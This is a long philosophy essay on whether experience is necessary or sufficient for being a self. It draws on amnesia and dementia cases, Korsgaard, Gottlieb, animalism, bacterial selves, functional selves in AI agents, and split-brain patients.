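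Klein and Nichols conclude that the sense of personal identity we get from remembering has two components. One supplies the content of the memory and the other its "mineness", and R.B. had lost only the second. If so, Reid was wrong to think that nobody can remember an event without being convinced that they were there.

Klein and Nichols also use R.B. to defend quasi-memory. Schechtman argued in 1990 that Parfit's idea faces a dilemma. Even if we delete the "nametag" that marks an apparent memory as mine, the memory still misrepresents what happened if the person who has it is not the person who had the experience, and is therefore a delusion. If we avoid that by assuming they are the same person, we presuppose identity again. Klein and Nichols reply that R.B.'s memories were accurate, so they weren't delusions. And one could coherently ask whether R.B. was still the same person as the boy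 on the beach, so the memories didn't presuppose that he was.

Roache thinks Klein and Nichols have misdescribed the case. R.B. said that his memory of studying with friends at MIT had "the feeling of imagining", as if his parents had told him about their own college days. To Roache this suggests that his memories lacked mineness only because they didn't feel like memories, much as George Harrison mistook a tune he had once heard for his own invention. She adds that memory couldn't normally be like this. Episodic memory lets us know about our past without working it out, and we couldn't do that if we were regularly unable to tell remembering from imagining.

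Klein (2016), in *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states*, replies with more of R.B.'s testimony, in which R.B. compared his old memories to watching a film about himself that he hadn't made. Klein points out that other disorders, including thought insertion and depersonalisation, also remove the feeling of owning one's mental states. He also argues that, on Roache's account, an unprecedented number of imaginings would have had to turn into genuine memories within months.

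This last argument doesn't work against Roache, because she says that R.B. had real memories that felt like imaginings, not that he was imagining things. On her account, only the feeling had to change. One of Klein's new quotations even fits her view, since R.B. says in it that his memories feel like facts he knows, such as that Washington was the first president. Klein also now holds that a retrieved scene without the feeling of ownership is "memory-like" but isn't recollection, which brings him close to Roache's position. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the feeling that something is a memory and the feeling that it is *mine* are two feelings or one, and R.B.'s remarks are too imprecise to settle this.

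Neither side disputes that R.B. felt no connection with the boy on the beach and then felt one eight months later, and this fact is more useful to the experiential view. Hardly anyone would say that he became a different person and then changed back. He said that he had never really doubted, intellectually, that the scenes came from his own life. So a feeling of ownership can't be what makes a past experience mine, and someone who lacks that feeling might still be responsible for what he did. Schechtman's own theory is harder to reconcile with the case, because it holds that a state is mine partly because I take it to be mine.

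### Dementia and who suffers later

Views of the self based on memory and views based on experience differ most over severe dementia. Suppose a woman has just learned that she has Alzheimer's disease. In ten years she may remember nothing of her life, and she is afraid that the patient in the nursing home will be in pain. The two kinds of view disagree about whether she should fear that pain as her own.

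Suppose a woman learns that she will lose her memory, and wonders whether to fear the pain the patient will feel afterwards. If identity consists in episodic memory, she shouldn't fear for herself any pain that comes after the patient has forgotten everything. She might pity the patient and pay for good care, but she would be doing it for somebody else. If survival depends on experience, the pain will be hers, provided that her consciousness continues in the right way.

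A follower of Locke can soften this result by appealing to overlapping chains of memory. Dementia usually advances slowly, and a patient who has forgotten last week may still remember her childhood, as H.M. did. But then whether she is still the same self depends on her last memory. Suppose that memory is of her grandmother's kitchen. While she can recall it, the pain in her hip belongs to the woman who received the diagnosis, but once she forgets it, the same pain belongs to someone else, which is hard to believe.

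Counting psychological links other than memory makes the change less abrupt. Klein and Nichols report that people's knowledge of their own character survives Alzheimer's disease, so a late-stage patient may still be linked to her earlier self by knowing, say, that she is stubborn. But it is no clearer why that knowledge should determine who is in pain than why memory should.

Relatives sometimes say that the person they knew has gone. On a memory-based view, this can be literally true, which is an advantage of that view. But I suspect most of them mean that the things they loved about her have gone. They don't usually think that a stranger has taken her place, and if the patient cries out they feel that *she* is suffering. This intuition counts against the idea that we last only as long as our memories do, though it doesn't prove that idea wrong. It fits animalism as well as the experiential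 view, because the organism survives too.

The experiential view also has an answer that doesn't depend on identity. Whoever the patient is, she is a self as long as she can feel pain, and her suffering matters for her own sake. Anyone who holds that she is no longer a self at all would have to explain why her pain should still be treated.

### Whether experience needs a few seconds of memory

None of the patients lost every form of memory, and perhaps no subject could. If each note of a melody vanished completely as the next one sounded, you would hear one note after another but never a tune. Sacks quotes the philosopher of music Victor Zuckerkandl, who wrote that in a melody "the past can be there without being remembered". Phenomenologists call this retention. The note that has just ended is still present to you *as* just ended, without your having to recall it.

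Wearing seems to have had retention. Deborah wrote that the momentum of the music carried him from bar to bar, and that he was lost again when it stopped. Sacks thinks his playing was too expressive and inventive to be only a well-practised series of movements. Even B had retention for two seconds, if Störring was right. So amnesia gives us no example of experience without retention.

Hearing a melody requires retention, because a melody consists of changes, and to hear a change you must in some way still have what came before. It doesn't follow that every experience requires retention. A steady ache doesn't consist of changes, and neither does the constant hunger of Hume's simple creature. Every ache lasts for some time, but something can last for a second without retaining its beginning. Still, an ache might not feel like anything to a subject for whom no moment was connected with the one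 before. I don't know of an argument that settles the matter.

If experience needs retention, then a self needs memory in this very thin sense. Defenders of the experiential view can easily accept this. Anything with experience would also have retention, so experience would still be sufficient for being a self, just as it would be if every experience had for-me-ness. They would only have to say that a self needs no memory beyond the few seconds that experience itself involves. But the amnesic patients can't establish that, because all of them kept skills, habits or knowledge that lasted far longer. Support for it has to come from newborns and from imagined creatures like Hume's.

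## Agency, responsibility and the difference between a self and a person

People with severe amnesia still make coffee, play chess and conduct choirs, so we can't learn from their cases whether a self could exist without acting. Some philosophers think a self is the one who decides and acts, so a being to whom things merely happened would not be a self.

### Korsgaard on having only one body

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1989) defends a view of this kind about persons. She is replying to Parfit, who had argued that no deep fact makes you the same subject of experience as whoever has your body next year. Korsgaard grants him this for the sake of argument and asks what makes you one person even now. You may be reading, tapping your foot and feeling thirsty, and you also have ambitions and vices that you aren't thinking about. She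 answers that you must act, and "you have only one body with which to act". If the two halves of your brain wanted different things and each sent its own orders to your limbs, neither would achieve anything until they agreed.

When you deliberate about whether to go for a run or stay in bed, you think of yourself as something over and above both desires that picks one of them for a reason, rather than waiting to see which is stronger. Korsgaard thinks you have to see yourself this way in order to choose, but she doesn't believe that the chooser is a separate thing inside you.

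Korsgaard extends the argument to unity over time. Careers and friendships take years, and even a trivial action extends a little into the future, so anyone who acts has to identify with a later self. She says that you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead, which reverses the usual view that you lead one life because you are one person. She compares a person to a state. People who share a territory and a history become a state only when they adopt a way of making decisions together.

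Korsgaard's account explains well why creatures like us have to treat ourselves as unified, but it is less convincing about what unites our experiences. She holds that the unity of consciousness is nothing more than the absence of any perceived difficulty in coordinating our mental activities. But she also says that two people who communicate can become a single agent for some purpose. If two people carry a piano downstairs and one has a sore back, the other doesn't feel the soreness, however smoothly they work together. So coordination doesn't seem to be what unites the first person's backache and view of the stairs in one consciousness.

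Korsgaard's main claim doesn't depend on this. In a footnote she accepts that the human animal is immediately conscious of its present experiences, and elsewhere she says that physical pains seem to have less to do with which person someone is than almost any other mental event. So she can agree that a creature in pain is a subject before it is an agent in her full sense. On this reading, agency makes someone a *person*, which is compatible with the experiential view.

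### Beings that cannot act

To show that a self needs agency, a critic would have to rule out subjects that experience the world but can't do anything in it. Galen Strawson imagined such beings in 1994 and called them the Weather Watchers. *Visual perception and self-movement* (Overgaard, 2012) describes them as rooted to the ground like trees and unable to move, but with a rich mental life. A Weather Watcher looks up in dry weather and "hopes the clouds are bringing rain". When a seed lands between two riverside rocks, it wants a tree to grow there. If such a being is possible, it is hard to deny that it is a self, even though it can't act.

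Some philosophers reply that a Weather Watcher couldn't see anything. Alva Noë holds that perceiving is a kind of skilful bodily activity. In *Precis of Action in perception*, Noë (2006) contrasts this with the ordinary picture, on which moving makes seeing possible without being part of it, as carrying a camera up a hill does for a photograph taken at the top.

Overgaard defends a weaker claim than Noë's. When he looks at his coffee cup, he sees only the front, yet the back seems to be there too because he understands that he would see it if he moved round the cup. If a creature that had never moved and couldn't conceive of moving saw the round rim of a cup gradually look more oval, it couldn't tell whether the cup was tilting or changing shape. Overgaard doubts that the difference would even make sense to it. He concludes that such a creature couldn't see solid objects out in the world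 as we do.

This doesn't rule out the Weather Watchers, because in Strawson's story they are mobile when young and take root later. Overgaard also accepts that people who become completely paralysed can still see. *What do Weather Watchers See?* (2007), which he wrote with Thor Grünbaum, argued that seeing spatial objects requires experience of one's own *voluntary* movements. By 2012 he doubted this, because being carried around might be enough.

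The whole dispute is also about sight. It doesn't suggest that a creature that had never moved couldn't feel warm, hungry or sore, and the experiential view needs only one such creature that feels sore.

Real cases of paralysis don't separate experience from agency as cleanly as hypothetical ones. Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, discusses a 23-year-old woman whom Adrian Owen and colleagues studied in 2006. She met the clinical criteria for a vegetative state, in which a patient has cycles of sleeping and waking but shows no sign of awareness. When the researchers scanned her brain and asked her to imagine certain things, her brain activity matched that of healthy volunteers. Owen's team concluded that she was conscious and had decided to cooperate. If they were right, she was still a subject though she could do nothing with her body, but she was also doing something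 by imagining what they asked her to.

### Whether attending and thinking are already actions

If mental acts count as actions, the Weather Watchers may be agents too. Korsgaard lists looking, listening, noticing, thinking and remembering among the activities of conscious animals, and says consciousness is a feature of these activities rather than a state that makes them possible. On that account, a Weather Watcher that watches a seed is already active, and no example could separate experience from agency.

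Strawson takes nearly the opposite view of thinking. Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, explains that Strawson recognises only two kinds of mental action, volition and "catalysis", which is preparing one's mind to receive thoughts. On this view, you can set yourself to solve a crossword clue, but then the answer comes to you or it doesn't. Wu's *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity* opens with a passage in which Strawson writes that reaching a decision is "really just reflex". If he is right, ordinary thinkers are not much more active than Weather Watchers. That seems too strong. Each digit may simply occur to someone doing long division in her head, but she is surely doing something, because she keeps herself on the task and goes back when she suspects a mistake.

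A defender of the experiential view doesn't have to settle to what extent thinking is something we do, because some experiences plainly aren't things we do. You can choose to attend to a mild ache, but you can't help attending to the pain when you touch a hot stove. Korsgaard points out that some people bear pain with courage and others in panic, and infers that even experiencing pain is something we can do in various ways. But bearing a pain is a response to it, and a newborn feels pain long before she can choose how to bear it.

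A critic could insist that merely feeling the burn is an activity. Every subject would then be an agent, so requiring agency would not rule out anything that the experiential view counts as a self. Defenders of the view would have to stop calling agency optional, but that would be a small concession.

### The sense of agency and the sense of ownership

Being an agent differs from feeling like one. Gallagher's "minimal self" is an immediate subject of experience with two aspects, which *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner, 2019) explains. The sense of agency is the sense that you are causing an action, and the sense of ownership is the sense that you are the one undergoing an experience. When you raise your arm, you normally have both. If somebody else lifts your arm, you still feel that it is your arm going up, but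 not that you are raising it.

Experiments suggest that the brain treats voluntary and involuntary movements differently. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues asked people to judge when a movement and its effect had happened. When the movement was voluntary, people perceived it as later than it was and its effect as earlier, so the two seemed closer together. This didn't happen when the researchers triggered the movement with a magnetic pulse to the brain. In an experiment by Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues, participants used one hand to move a robot that made a second robot touch their other hand. The touch felt more ticklish when the researchers delayed it. These effects show that people perceive the results of their own actions differently from other events, but they are at best indirect evidence of a *feeling* of agency, because a person could misjudge the timing without any feeling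 about who controlled the movement.

The same distinction may help explain thought insertion. A patient who complains that somebody else's thought is in *his* mind perhaps keeps the sense of owning the thought but loses the sense of having produced it. This would explain how he can say something that sounds contradictory. But it can't fully explain why he attributes the thought to somebody else, because most people are used to having thoughts they didn't deliberately produce. A song may run through your head all morning against your will, and you don't conclude that somebody else put it there.

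Someone can lose the sense of agency over a movement or a thought and still be the subject who experiences it. A patient who finds a thought alien, for example, is still the one it distresses. These losses are partial, however. Someone troubled by a few alien thoughts still acts in most of his life, so his case doesn't show by itself that a self could lack agency altogether.

### Gottlieb's distinction between subjects and persons

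So far the candidates for selves without agency include sore newborns and perhaps a creature that never moves. Most people would hesitate to call either of them a person in Locke's sense, someone who can answer for past actions and plan for the future. Gottlieb makes this hesitation into a theory, which he calls Subject Essentialism. It has two parts:

1. We are essentially subjects of experience, and we last as long as our stream of consciousness continues in the right way.
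2. We are persons only contingently, and whether we are persons depends on mental abilities other than experience.

On this theory, being a person is somewhat like being a nurse or a New Yorker. I could stop being a person and still exist, but I couldn't survive becoming a zombie, a body with no experience. Animalists agree that we are persons only contingently, but think we are essentially organisms. Gottlieb assumes the first part of his theory and argues for the second, without arguing against animalism.

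Gottlieb thinks the ability that matters most is accessing one's own experiences. What the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness requires only that a state be available for use, and Gottlieb points out that a state can be available without ever being used. In an example he borrows from Block, you are deep in conversation while a pneumatic drill roars outside, and you notice it only at noon. You had presumably been hearing it all along. Your experience of the drill was *accessible* before noon, but you hadn't *accessed* it, so you had formed no beliefs about the drill and had nothing to say about it. Gottlieb thinks personhood requires actually using one's experiences, because memories and plans depend on this.

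His argument depends on a distinction that Schechtman drew in 2014. A mother finds Dick, Jane and their dog Spot beside a broken lamp. She first has to work out which of them knocked it over. If it was Jane, the mother then has to decide whether Jane is to blame, because she may have pushed it in a tantrum or fallen on it during a seizure. In the first step, the mother treats Jane as a *forensic unit*, somebody about whom questions of responsibility and self-concern can sensibly arise. A *moral self* is narrower, including only the actions for which a person really is accountable and the experiences that it really is rational for her to care about as her own. If Jane had a seizure, it still makes sense to ask whether she is to blame for the lamp, but she should not be punished.

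Gottlieb wants to show that continuing experience doesn't guarantee even a forensic unit. The argument runs:

1. An earlier and a later being are the same person only if they are the same forensic unit.
2. An earlier and a later being can share one continuous stream of consciousness without being the same forensic unit.
3. So sharing a stream of consciousness doesn't make them the same person.

He then argues by elimination. Someone stays the same person over time because of something mental, either the continuity of experience or psychological continuity, meaning the causal links between earlier and later memories, beliefs, desires and intentions. It isn't the continuity of experience, so it must be psychological continuity. He doesn't think we could have psychological continuity without the continuity of experience, because in beings like us the same person must also be the same subject.

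### The Afterlife and the pains of a man who wants nothing

Two imaginary cases support the second premise. In *The Afterlife*, John dies and his stream of consciousness continues in another world. He has no memories, beliefs, desires or intentions, and he can't form any. He sees, hears and tastes, but he can't access what he experiences. Gottlieb imagines him on a luxury cruise, eating lobster and bananas foster. If someone asks John whether he is tasting bananas, he can't answer. All his experiences are like hearing the drill before noon. Gottlieb concludes that John, while still on Earth, has no reason to care about this future for his own sake, even though it will be his.

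Gottlieb also compares John with the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and whose life Gottlieb considers barely better than none. This comparison confuses whether a future would be good with whether it is *mine to worry about*. A prisoner facing decades in solitary confinement worries about them because they will be so bleak. John's empty future may be worth nothing to him, but it doesn't follow that it is no concern of his.

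Defenders of phenomenal continuity have used pain to argue their case. Dainton and the philosopher Tim Bayne say that people would have "reasons to be afraid" of future pain even if only the stream of consciousness connected them with the future sufferer. If John's afterlife contained agony instead of lobster, most of us would expect him to dread it.

Gottlieb calls this impulse natural but mistaken. He distinguishes a pain, which is a kind of sensation, from its *painfulness*, the fact that it hurts. People with pain asymbolia seem to have pain without painfulness, since they report pains that don't bother them. According to some theories, a sensation hurts only because we want it to stop. On Colin Klein's theory, it hurts because we have a further mental command directed at it. John has no wants and no commands, so nothing would hurt him on either theory. Gottlieb adds that it is rational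 to want to spare your future self a painful experience only if that self will not want it.

If those theories of pain are wrong, the reply fails. Many people would say that we want pain to stop *because* it hurts. If so, John could be hurt without wanting anything. The reply also applies only to very unusual cases like John's. In Dainton and Bayne's example, a machine replaces your psychology with that of a man named Smith while your stream of consciousness continues. Whoever results has plenty of desires and would badly want any pain to stop. The case of the woman who learns that she has Alzheimer's disease is similar, because the patient in the nursing home will want relief. So Gottlieb's remarks about John give neither you nor the woman a reason not to be afraid.

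Jeff McMahan takes a position in between. He holds that as long as the parts of the brain that produce consciousness still exist and work, we have reason for a "minimal" degree of concern for our own future, and that closer psychological ties make stronger concern appropriate. Gottlieb answers that consciousness may be what allows a being's life to go well or badly, but that this isn't enough to make it rational for me to care how my own life will go. The examples seem to support McMahan's view better, because it explains why a cruise that John can't remember or enjoy has little appeal, and why he would still have some reason to avoid torture there.

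### The Murder and the limits of blame

Gottlieb's other case concerns responsibility. In *The Murder*, John hates Bill and kills him. Immediately afterwards, a device erases John's psychology but leaves his stream of consciousness unbroken. The new John forms memories and intentions like anybody else. He is cheerful and forgiving, remembers nothing of Bill, and can't imagine wanting to kill anyone. Gottlieb thinks the new John isn't even a *potential* target of blame. By contrast, someone who killed after being drugged against his will might have an excuse, but he would still be the right person to ask about it.

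Schechtman's lamp example can support the opposite verdict. If the first step is only to find out who did it, then John did it, and Gottlieb himself accepts this when he says that the new John is the thing that committed the murder. The erasure could then count as an excuse, like Jane's seizure. John would be the same forensic unit but a different moral self, which is not enough to support the second premise.

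The case becomes harder if John arranged the erasure himself. Gottlieb still thinks it would be wrong to blame him. Gottlieb isn't worried that murderers would exploit this, because he thinks having one's psychology erased is nearly as bad as dying, or worse. Korsgaard, by contrast, holds that people can remain the same through drastic change if they bring it about themselves, but not if it is done to them from outside. On that view, John might still have to answer for Bill's death.

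In *The Afterlife*, concern for one's own future seems to lapse because no desires remain, whereas in *The Murder* blame seems to lapse because the desires are new. Gottlieb doesn't show that concern also lapses when the desires are new, and most people would probably fear being tortured after such an erasure, as Dainton and Bayne expect. So one of the relations that make up personhood may hold without another. A person could have reason to fear a punishment even if her later self would not deserve blame.

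Even so, Gottlieb's distinction is useful to the experiential view because it allows a newborn, a Weather Watcher and the John of *The Afterlife* to be selves without anyone having to hold them responsible for anything. The drawback is that, if Gottlieb is right, we usually want to remain a person when we hope to survive an operation, and remaining a self is not enough.

He applies his theory to Owen's patient and says that she has lost what matters in survival unless she can access her conscious states. She seems a poor example, because she apparently understood an instruction and did what it asked, which is hard to do without access to what one has heard. His conclusion would fit a patient who has experiences but can't use them in any way, and nobody knows how to identify such a patient.

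### Whether moral concern depends on experience or on agency

Some philosophers also put agency at the centre of ethics. In her later book *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that we have duties to animals because they pursue what is good for them. In *Justice for Animals* (2023), Martha Nussbaum argues that it is unjust to thwart an animal's significant striving. Yet both restrict their claims to animals that can feel. In *Boundaries of Consideration* (2023), Godfrey-Smith asks why they need this restriction if agency is what matters.

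He thinks agency is more widespread than feeling. When researchers played the sound of a flying bee to evening primroses, the flowers made their nectar sweeter within three minutes, which probably helps to attract pollinators. He counts this as a simple way for the plant to seek its own good, although he doubts that plants feel anything. If agency alone were enough for moral concern, plants would deserve it too, which he doesn't accept. He thinks agency doesn't matter at all without feeling, but in complex beings like us it matters a great deal, for reasons that go beyond pleasure and pain.

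Godfrey-Smith admits that this combination isn't very systematic, and he doesn't claim that the facts require it. He regards the limits of feeling as something to discover and the boundaries of moral concern as something to decide on reasonably. Comparing a primrose with a Weather Watcher gives his decision some support. The primrose acts and presumably feels nothing, while the Weather Watcher feels and can't act. If a drought left only enough water for one of them, few people would give it to the primrose, because only the Weather Watcher would be thirsty.

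Agency affects what we owe to beings that already have experience. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against her will has wronged her even if she feels better afterwards. A newborn has not yet made any choice that a surgeon could override, so the surgeon's main duty is to keep her from suffering and help her get well.

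## Whether there can be a self without experience

Experience would not be necessary for selfhood if something like the evening primrose could be a self without feeling anything, or if one of us could exist without any experience. It could still be sufficient.

### Zombification

Dainton and Bayne (2005), in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, defend the necessity of experience by imagining a fate they call zombification. You permanently lose all capacity for experience, but your body lives on and can do everything you can do now. It might go to work, laugh at jokes and complain of toothache, and nobody would notice the difference. Dainton and Bayne suspect that many people would react to this prospect much as they react to imminent death: "one aspect of my mind might survive, but I won't!"

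The inference runs:

1. After zombification, your body, your behaviour and the abilities behind it remain, and only experience has gone.
2. You would no longer exist.
3. So you cannot exist without at least the capacity for experience.

The loss has to be permanent, because most people think they survive a night of dreamless sleep.

Real injuries don't isolate experience like this. McMahan, in *Brain death, cortical death and persistent vegetative state*, says that most of us, when we imagine irreversibly losing all capacity for consciousness or mental activity, imagine ceasing to exist. But a patient whose cerebrum permanently stops working loses thought, memory and experience together, so we can't tell from her case which loss mattered. Zombification removes only experience, but it may be impossible. On functionalist theories of consciousness, having experience is having inner states that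 play the right roles in guiding behaviour. If such a theory is true, a body whose inner workings still guided it exactly as yours do would still have experience.

Even if zombification is possible, animalists can say that you might still exist afterward but have lost everything that made existing worthwhile, which would be as bad as death. Gottlieb reports that Eric Olson, a leading animalist, accepts that concern for one's own future usually goes along with identity but denies that it must.

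Gottlieb's own example helps the animalist. In *The Afterlife*, John still exists, yet Gottlieb thinks his fate may be worse than literal death. If Gottlieb is right, people can dread a future as they dread death even though they will still exist.

A defender of the experiential view can answer that zombification seems to go deeper than deprivation. Someone who goes deaf is deprived of music, but a zombie doesn't seem to be deprived of anything, because nobody is there to miss it. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* makes a similar point: perhaps a flower can have a good life, but it sounds like a category mistake to call that life good *for the flower*. By the same reasoning, nothing is good or bad for a zombie. But flowers exist even though nothing is good for them, so the comparison supports the claim that only beings with experience have interests without settling whether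 the zombie is you.

We also can't settle whether a zombie is you by asking what you should fear. That question helped in the case of the woman with Alzheimer's disease because the patient could be in pain. A zombie never feels pain, so you have nothing to fear from what happens to it, whether or not it is you.

Even if you would be gone, it wouldn't follow that the zombie is not a self. Someone who defines a self by its memories and plans could say that a new self had taken over your body.

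### Organisms that maintain themselves

R. D. V. Glasgow goes much further and argues that bacteria are selves. Glasgow (2018), in *Minimal Selfhood and the Origins of Consciousness*, starts from reflexive phrases such as "I wash myself". A person who stops washing still exists, but an organism that stops producing and maintaining itself does not. On his account, a self consists of such self-directed activity, and full minimal selfhood requires three forms of it:

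- **Self-maintenance.** It keeps itself going by taking in energy.
- **Self-reproduction.** It multiplies, for example by dividing.
- **Self-containment.** It makes its own boundary, and its parts depend on one another.

A whirlpool organises itself and a forest fire spreads itself, but neither does all three things, so Glasgow would call them merely self-like.

Glasgow's favourite example is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which has no nervous system. About ten thousand receptors span its membrane, and they respond to more than fifty attractants and repellents. When a receptor detects one of these substances, a chain of proteins inside the cell adjusts the motors that drive its flagella, and the cell either keeps swimming or tumbles into a new direction. He describes it as moving towards what is good for itself and away from what is bad for itself. The cell does have a boundary between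 itself and everything else, and it behaves in ways that preserve what is inside.

Glasgow doesn't think that minimal selfhood implies consciousness, although he argues that some predatory single-celled organisms, such as amoebae, may have an elementary form of consciousness. He does think that consciousness logically depends on minimal selfhood. If so, whatever has experience is a self in his sense, so he can accept that experience is sufficient for being a self and deny only that it is necessary. He would also have to reject Galen Strawson's view that a single spark of experience could occur alone in a void, because nothing there would maintain, reproduce or contain itself.

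### Whether I was ever a foetus

Animalists make a claim about us rather than about selves in general. Olson (1997), in *Was I Ever a Fetus?*, calls his version the Biological View. On this view, you are an organism, and you exist as long as vital functions such as metabolism and circulation continue. Gaining the ability to think is a change you go through, like becoming a musician.

His main evidence comes from foetal development. The cerebrum can't work as an organ of thought until synapses connect its neurons, which happens roughly 25 to 32 weeks after fertilisation, according to the embryologists he cites. So a five-month-old foetus probably feels nothing. If I can't exist without the capacity for experience, then I was never a five-month-old foetus.

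Olson aimed this argument at theories on which identity depends on memory or on abilities such as reasoning. Those theories also imply that nobody was ever a newborn. He noted that a theory could avoid this implication by requiring only primitive mental capacities, but he doubted that anyone held such a theory. Eight years later Dainton and Bayne wrote that "no cognitive sophistication is necessary for our survival". So defenders of the experiential view can accept that I was once a newborn, but they still have to account for the foetus.

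One reply is that the foetus "became" me only in the sense that sparks become a conflagration, by developing into me without being me. Olson asks us to imagine a five-year-old who finds her baby brother disgusting. When her parents remind her that she was once a baby, they mean that she herself weighed twenty pounds and cried at night, not that she developed out of something that did. He thinks people mean the same thing when they say they were once in their mother's womb.

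Anyone who denies that I was once a foetus has to explain what happened to the foetus. If it ceased to exist when it became able to feel, then it perished by gaining an ability, which Olson finds absurd. If it instead grew up and now shares all its matter with me, although I am not it, then that animal has my brain and behaves exactly as I do, so it should be conscious if I am. There would then be two conscious beings in my chair, and neither could know which of the two it was.

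The sufficiency claim makes the experiential view harder to defend, because it implies that a conscious human animal is a self. That animal was once a foetus with no experience, so something that is a self existed without experience. A defender could reply that perhaps only the brain, or some part of it, strictly has experiences, and that the animal has them in the way that a car is loud because its horn is. But it would then be odd to say that I am the brain and not the animal that walks and eats.

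A simpler answer is to distinguish two claims that "experience is necessary for being a self" could make:

- Nothing is a self *at a time when* it lacks the capacity for experience.
- Nothing that is a self could *ever exist* without that capacity.

The foetus is a problem only for the stronger claim, that selves could never exist without the capacity. On the weaker claim, I existed before I was a self, much as a woman exists before she is a parent. Olson and Witt, in *Against Person Essentialism*, find a similar difficulty in the view that every person is essentially intelligent and self-conscious, since it implies that nothing can acquire or lose those properties. Likewise, if everything that has experience has it essentially, nothing can exist without experience and later begin to have it. The weaker claim avoids this result, but it is no longer an account of what it takes for us to exist.

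Peter Unger proposed as a compromise that I could exist before I had any mental capacities but can't exist without them now. This would let a defender of the experiential view say that I was once a foetus and also that zombification would end me. Olson objects with the case of Mary, who grows from a foetus into an adult and then has an accident that leaves only a living body with no mental life. If a foetus lasts as long as its biological life does, Mary survives as that body, because she was once a foetus. But if an adult can't outlast her mind, Mary doesn't survive, so the two claims together lead to a contradiction.

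A single rule for her whole life could avoid the contradiction. Olson tries to write one in a footnote, but it takes three alternative clauses, and he doubts that such a rule is coherent, let alone attractive. Its complexity seems to me less of a problem than denying that I was a foetus, but a defender would still need to explain why starting to have experience should change what a thing needs in order to exist.

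### Bodies without a cerebrum

Olson imagines an accident that destroys your cerebrum but spares your brainstem. Your body still wakes and sleeps, coughs, swallows and fights infection. Olson stipulates that, unlike Owen's patient, it has lost the structures needed for awareness. He thinks it is the same animal as before, because its life never stopped.

Some people think that a brainstem might support simple feelings. If it does, the patient in Olson's example could be a subject, and the experiential view would then imply, as Olson holds, that she still exists. The problem about the beginning of life would remain, because a human organism, which Olson thinks begins perhaps two weeks after conception, has no nervous system at first.

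Animalism also faces a hard case, in which surgeons move your cerebrum into another head and someone wakes up with your memories and character. Many people think that person would be you. Olson says that you would stay behind, having lost an organ, just as if the surgeons had taken a kidney. Many readers find this at least as hard to believe as never having been a foetus, since the body left behind may feel nothing and the person in the other bed remembers your childhood. *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence* (Duncan 2019) also argues against animalism, from the certainty that one lasts through a single thought.

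Some animalists respond that a human animal persists only while it is at least minimally sentient. Madden similarly warns against treating biology and psychology as opposed. A sentient animal would go wherever its cerebrum went, if that is where sentience lies, but the animalist then loses the best argument for animalism, because an early foetus isn't sentient either.

### Functional selves and self-models

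A self might need neither experience nor a living body. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, define a functional self by four components that guide behaviour: attributing thoughts and actions to itself, autobiographical memory, a self-model with beliefs, and goals against which it evaluates outcomes. A component counts only if changing it would change what the system later does, so a program that just repeats a statement about who it is doesn't qualify. They apply the account to AI agents built around language models, which can store records of their past and use them in later decisions. On their criterion of identity, two systems are the same functional self to the degree that their present memories, beliefs and goals are alike and play similar causal roles, whatever their histories. An agent could therefore keep its self after moving to a different model, and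 two fresh copies would share one self until their memories diverged. The account is most appealing for an agent that keeps an old commitment without any current instruction to do so, even when this sets back its other goals. Yoshizawa and Kanai propose experiments to look for such behaviour, but leave open whether the agent feels anything. They also don't assume that their criterion settles numerical identity.

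Thomas Metzinger gives self-models an even larger role but concludes that there are no selves. In *Being No One* (2003), he argues that the brain produces a conscious model of the whole organism, which makes experiences seem to be mine, centres the world on me, and makes me seem to be one lasting individual. He calls the model "transparent" because people can't introspect the processes that produce it, much as they may not notice the glass in a very clean window. So they don't recognise it as a model and think they are in direct contact with a self.

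If Metzinger is right that there are no selves, the necessity claim is trivially true, because nothing without experience is a self. He opposes the sufficiency claim, because he thinks people have experiences but are not selves. But much of what he rejects is the lasting individual that the model portrays, so someone who uses "self" to mean only a subject of experience can accept most of his account of how the brain produces our picture of ourselves.

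### Where the accounts really disagree

The table applies the accounts to four cases, assuming that the foetus and the body without a cerebrum have no capacity for experience. Because animalism is a theory of what we are, it has no entry for the bacterium.

| Case | Experiential view | Self-maintaining organism | Animalism | Functional self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | A self only if it has experience | A self | – | Not a self |
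| Foetus at five months | Not a self | A self | One of us | Not a self |
| Living body without a cerebrum | Not a self | A self | One of us | Not a self |
| Zombified adult | Not a self | A self | Still the same individual | A self |

Some of these disagreements, including those over the bacterium, the worm and the zombie's functional self, are only about the word "self". Dainton and Bayne can accept that the zombie has your memories, in the sense that information about your past still guides what it does, and that these memories are organised as yours were, but they would still say that you had gone.

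Philosophers disagree about whether a self without experience can have interests. When Glasgow says that food is good for a bacterium, he may mean only that food keeps it going, as oil is good for an engine. Yoshizawa and Kanai make the stronger claim that functional selves may have interests of their own, such as completing their projects. They rely on theories of welfare on which it can be good for someone to get what they want even if they feel nothing, and they concede that a sentience requirement is a serious alternative. On the experiential view, if nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing, then deleting an agent without experience may be wasteful or unkind to its users, but it doesn't harm the agent.

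The disagreement with animalism is about our own existence. Suppose an accident has destroyed a woman's cerebrum, and her daughter sits by the bed holding her hand. If animalism is true, the daughter is with her mother. If we can't exist without the capacity for experience, her mother has died and only her living body remains. Both sides could consider the same care and grief appropriate, and they can state their disagreement without using the word "self".

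## Split brains and the counting of selves

If a self is a subject of experience, a human body contains as many selves as subjects. Nearly everyone assumes that the number is one. We already have reason to doubt this for some animals, such as the octopus, which has most of its neurons in its arms. Split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, raise the same doubt about humans. In some experiments, such a patient names one thing and draws another, as if two subjects had each seen half of the display.

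### Cutting the corpus callosum

The corpus callosum is a thick band of nerve fibres that joins the left and right halves of the cerebrum. In some people with severe epilepsy, seizures start on one side and spread across the band to the other. When drugs fail, a surgeon can contain the seizures by cutting the band, an operation called a callosotomy, which is now rare. In some of the earliest patients, surgeons also cut several smaller connections.

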